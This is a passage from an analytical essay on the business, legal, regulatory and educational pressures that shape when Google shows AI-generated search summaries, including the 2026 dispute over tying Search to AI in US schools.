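Computing costs, by contrast, are a reason to show fewer AI answers, though probably a weaker one than they once were. On Alphabet's October 2024 earnings call, Pichai said the cost of queries with AI Overviews had fallen by more than 90% in 18 months. Rijo reported that Alphabet has $1.08 trillion of commitments extending past 2031, but that figure covers the whole company, including a cloud business whose revenue doubled in a year. That cloud growth is relevant because Google could sell some of the computing capacity it uses for summaries.

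Google reported in 2025 that people make more than 5 trillion searches a year. At the latest quarter's rate, Search earns about $253 billion a year, or roughly five cents per search. If a summary costs a fifth of a cent, which is an invented figure, one additional average search for every 25 summaries would cover their cost. However, the searches that summaries encourage may earn less than average.

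Discarding a finished draft saves no money, so a company that watches its costs will be more willing to block whole types of query before the model writes anything.

### How the company's threshold can differ from the user's

The search rule from the theory section shows how much these incentives could matter. As before, a right answer is worth 1 to the user and the links are worth 0.6. The table gives the confidence a company would require before showing an answer if it weighed only the user's interest, if it also gained 0.1 from every answer it showed, and if it ignored nine-tenths of the harm from wrong answers.

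| What the company weighs | Harm of 1 | Harm of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user's interest | 0.80 | 0.992 |
| The user's interest plus a gain of 0.1 per answer | 0.75 | 0.990 |
| A tenth of the harm | 0.64 | 0.933 |

The business gain matters mainly for low-stakes queries. On a dangerous query, it raises the acceptable chance of error only from 0.8% to 1.0%, while ignoring most of the harm raises it to 6.7%. For questions about drug doses and emergencies, whether a search company pays for the harm its mistakes cause therefore matters more than whether it profits from ads.

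Bad publicity led Google to withdraw particular summaries, but it hasn't visibly hurt revenue. The Guardian published its investigation of health overviews in January 2026, and Search revenue grew faster that quarter than in any of the other four quarters described above.

### Liability for generated text

Lawsuits could make a search company pay for more of the harm its AI answers cause. In the United States, Section 230, a 1996 law, generally protects websites from liability for content that somebody else provides. It fairly clearly covers a list of links, but it is much less clear whether it covers a summary that the company's own model wrote. Showing only links is therefore usually the safer legal choice.

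Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google for defamation in 2025. The company alleged that it lost customers because an AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing it. The claim-by-claim checks described earlier are well suited to this kind of error, since a lawsuit against a named company should appear in a cited page. A search engine could reasonably require stronger support for any accusation against a named person or business.

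In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a suit brought by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of embezzlement. The court relied partly on ChatGPT's warnings that it could make mistakes, and the journalist who had received the answer hadn't believed it. Google also shows warnings, but someone searching for a solar installer, unlike a journalist testing a chatbot, may simply call another company. If courts give warnings a lot of weight, search companies will have a reason to add more, which would reduce their legal risk much more than it reduces the number of people who believe a wrong answer.

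Defamation law also protects only reputations, so it wouldn't cover the overview that gave the wrong diet for pancreatic cancer. Other kinds of suit could cover harm to the user. NPR's *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (2026) describes a November 2026 suit by North Carolina parents against Google over its Gemini chatbot's role in helping their 13-year-old daughter plan her suicide. That case concerns a long conversation with a chatbot, so a ruling might not apply to search summaries. But if courts held companies responsible for dangerous advice, the companies would have more reason to apply a high threshold to the queries that need one.

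### Competition cases

Competition regulators are concerned instead with harm to publishers. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites a survey of premium publishers whose visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025 were down a median of 10% from a year earlier. It also cites a study that estimates AI Overviews reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%, and mentions a travel blog that closed after losing 90% of its traffic, though such an extreme case doesn't indicate the typical loss.

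In December 2025 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether Google uses publishers' work in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them fairly, and whether publishers who refuse would lose their place in Search. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue. Alphabet's revenue passed $400 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine would be over $40 billion, although fines are usually far below the maximum.

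The UK's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search in October 2025, which lets the regulator set rules for how Google behaves. In January 2026 the regulator proposed requiring Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews.

Google has done better in the United States. Chegg, an online study company, and Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, brought antitrust suits over the damage AI Overviews did to their businesses. According to NPR, their argument depended on convincing the court that AI Overviews were a separate product from Search, and the judge dismissed both cases.

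None of these cases depends on whether a summary is correct. If a regulator made Google pay for content, every summary would cost more, so Google might show fewer low-value ones, but the payments would not specifically discourage dangerous ones.

### The publisher opt-out

By August 2026, Google was rolling out a way for websites to opt out of its AI search features (Southern, 2026, *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now*). Before that, publishers could keep their text out of AI Overviews only by blocking Google from showing excerpts, which also removed the description under their ordinary links. The new control came about six months after the UK regulator's proposal, so regulation is a likely reason for it.

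An opt-out can make a summary worse without making the links worse. If the county that tests the water at Lake Orrin opts out, its notice can still appear among the links, so the links-only page is as useful as before. But the model has to write the summary from the tourist board's page and the forum thread, which are relevant but not sufficient.

The effect of opt-outs depends on how many pages contain the answer. Suppose 30% of websites opt out, independently of each other. If five pages have the answer, the chance of losing all of them is about 0.2%. With two pages it is 9%, and with one it is 30%. If the search engine requires two sources to agree, a question with only two good pages would fail that test 51% of the time.

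Websites won't opt out of AI answers independently. News publishers share the same complaint and may act together, which could remove most of the professional reporting on a breaking story at once. Companies with something to sell have an incentive to stay, as do people who plant falsehoods in data voids. A search engine that keeps answering as often after many sites opt out is probably accepting weaker evidence, so auditors should track both how often it answers and how many sites have opted out.

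For now, many publishers may decide that opting out isn't worth it. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, clicks to websites rose when the whole overview disappeared. A publisher that opts out alone gets no such benefit if Google writes the summary from a competitor's article, and it loses any clicks from its citation. Southern also reported that Google had begun to put Top Stories, its selection of news articles, inside AI Overviews. If opting out also removes a publisher from that selection, the decision becomes even harder.

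### Opening summaries automatically

Google can also show people more generated text without answering more queries. In August 2026, for example, it began to open overviews in full. Schwartz described the effect as similar to AI Mode, but within the ordinary results page. This matches Pichai's description a month earlier of "one seamless search experience" across overviews and AI Mode.

Showing an overview in full puts more errors on the screen. The audit of trending queries found about 1.4 unsupported claims per overview. If a collapsed overview shows four of its roughly 13 claims and the errors are spread evenly, a reader sees only about 0.4 unsupported claims before pressing "Show more". A full overview also pushes the links further down, so fewer people may reach a page that would correct the mistake. Under the search rule, both effects are reasons to require more confidence before showing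 an overview in full than before showing its first few lines. Google hasn't said whether it does this.

The change doesn't clearly benefit advertising. Ads above the overview stay in place, but ads below it move down with the links. Attributing the change to ad revenue would require knowing how many ads are in each position and how clicks on them changed.

### The dispute over schools

The most open argument about withholding AI answers began in American schools. Google (2026) announced in an August update for administrators that Gemini was on by default for students of all ages in Google Classroom, its system for assigning and collecting schoolwork, except where a school had already turned it off for students. In September the country's two largest school districts restricted AI for a year. New York City's ban covers students through eighth grade, and Los Angeles banned all students from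 using generative AI on school devices.

On 3 November Google changed its approach, announcing new controls for schools in *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026). Schwartz (2026) quotes the announcement at length in *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*. Gemini, related AI tools and Google Search itself will be off for all students from kindergarten to twelfth grade until a school administrator turns each one on. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* that the change would take effect early in 2027.

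The announcement included no option to turn on Search without its AI features. Phillips, Google's vice president for education, told The New York Times that "Search and AI are deeply integrated" and that students at schools that ban AI would not have access to Search (ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026)).

Google said it made the change because schools should control AI in their classrooms, and because teachers, researchers and policymakers had asked for this. It described the result as "more choice, not less". That is true of Gemini, which had been on by default. But a school that wants Search to show links without summaries has lost its best option, even though the remaining choice is now explicit.

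Google also offered an alternative to withholding an answer. When Search recognizes certain kinds of homework requests, such as a pasted physics problem or a request for help with a book report, it will guide the student through the work step by step instead of giving the answer. Google planned to begin with a pilot in some US schools later in November.

Guided learning addresses a weakness in the usual case for showing a summary. For a student practicing physics, a correct answer can be less useful than links, or even harmful, because it removes the reason for the exercise. Better accuracy would not change that, but a good hint might be more useful than either an answer or links. Common Sense Media's *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* shows that the existing features were far from giving only hints, since AI Overviews and AI Mode completed all 180 homework assignments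 in its tests. Repeating those assignments with guided learning turned on would be a simple test of the new feature.

Guided learning still depends on recognizing homework. A pasted exam question is easy to recognize, but a one-word search is harder. *A big fight over a little box of text* (Altavena, 2026) gives the example of "mitochondria", which brings up an overview with a diagram and a list of functions. The query alone can't show whether a student is supposed to find and compare sources or just needs a reminder. A teacher would know, but Google gives teachers no way to withhold the overview for one lesson.

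Guided learning also doesn't resolve the safety objection. Common Sense Media gave the AI search features its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk", after they failed in all five categories of severe harm it tested, and their failures included missing signs of suicide risk.

### Objections and workarounds

Politicians objected mainly to Google's use of its market power. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, accused the company of using a monopoly to force AI into public schools. Tangermann (2026), in *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews*, reported that Senator Bernie Sanders called the policy "extortion" and that Senator Richard Blumenthal accused Google of putting profits first. Senator Ed Markey wrote to Pichai to demand that schools be able to disable AI without losing Search.

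Educators worried about losing a tool they use every day. Hank Thiele, an Illinois superintendent who has worked with Google Classroom for almost two decades and is not opposed to AI, told NPR that the "AI or nothing" approach may have badly damaged schools' trust in Google. Los Angeles school board member Kelly Gonez called it an effort to "hold school districts hostage" (Merod (2026), in *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?*).

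Google had not offered schools a way to turn off AI Overviews, and some districts found their own. Gonez spoke at a meeting on Friday 13 November, and by the following Monday AI Overviews had disappeared from the district's devices, according to ABC News. The district said it had suspended them temporarily to keep students' experiences "age-appropriate and safe", and it probably used another company's software. Fairfax County in Virginia has developed a browser plug-in for the same purpose. By early December, Altavena reported that Chicago was also resisting and that software companies were competing to sell districts a workaround.

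These workarounds make it hard to accept "deeply integrated" as a technical reason. Google already shows many results pages without an overview, and its Web filter shows only links. Google may mean that its ranking software also uses AI, which is true, but districts are asking it to remove only the generated text. Integration could still be an obstacle in a weaker sense, because Google would have to maintain a separate version of Search for schools and keep AI Mode out of it as both products change. That is a matter of cost and priorities, and Google could say so. Schools that rely on outside software have the same maintenance problem, and they don't know what Google will change next.

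### What the schools dispute shows about motive

Tracy Pizzo, who worked at Google for more than a decade, suggested to NPR that Google has a legal reason not to give schools an off switch for AI in Search. By Pizzo's account, Google had just defeated Chegg and Penske because the judge accepted that Search and AI were one integrated product, and an off switch for schools would be evidence that they can be separated. Antitrust experts consulted by NPR were not entirely convinced but didn't dismiss the theory. Google did not answer NPR's questions about it.

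The timing fits, but there are reasons for doubt. The Web filter already shows that Google can separate the links from the summary, so a switch for schools would add little evidence of that. US courts also decide whether two products are separate largely by asking whether customers want them separately, and the districts' demands are evidence that they do, whether or not Google agrees to them. Pichai was also describing a single "seamless" experience to investors in July, before the judge's decision. The lawsuits were already under way, so lawyers may have influenced that language too, but making the products hard to distinguish was clearly also a commercial plan.

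A second theory is that Google wants to form habits early. Rogelberg cites an internal Google presentation from November 2020 on the value of reaching students: "You get that loyalty early, and potentially for life." A Google spokesperson said the documents mischaracterized its work. The presentation is first-hand evidence that somebody at Google saw schools as a source of future customers, but it predates AI Overviews and concerns Google's presence in schools generally. The theory also fits the new policy badly, because a student whose school blocks Search will form the habit of using something else. ABC News reported that schools were already considering other search engines.

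Direct advertising revenue is a weaker explanation for why Google keeps AI in school searches. Google's *Guide to AI in Education* rules out ads in its core services for schools and says that Google never uses data from school accounts to personalize ads. Search is not a core service, so the ban on ads doesn't cover it, but the ban on personalization limits what Google can earn from a student's searches. If Google expects to profit from keeping AI in those searches, most of the profit would have to come later, from adults who learned to search with AI as students.
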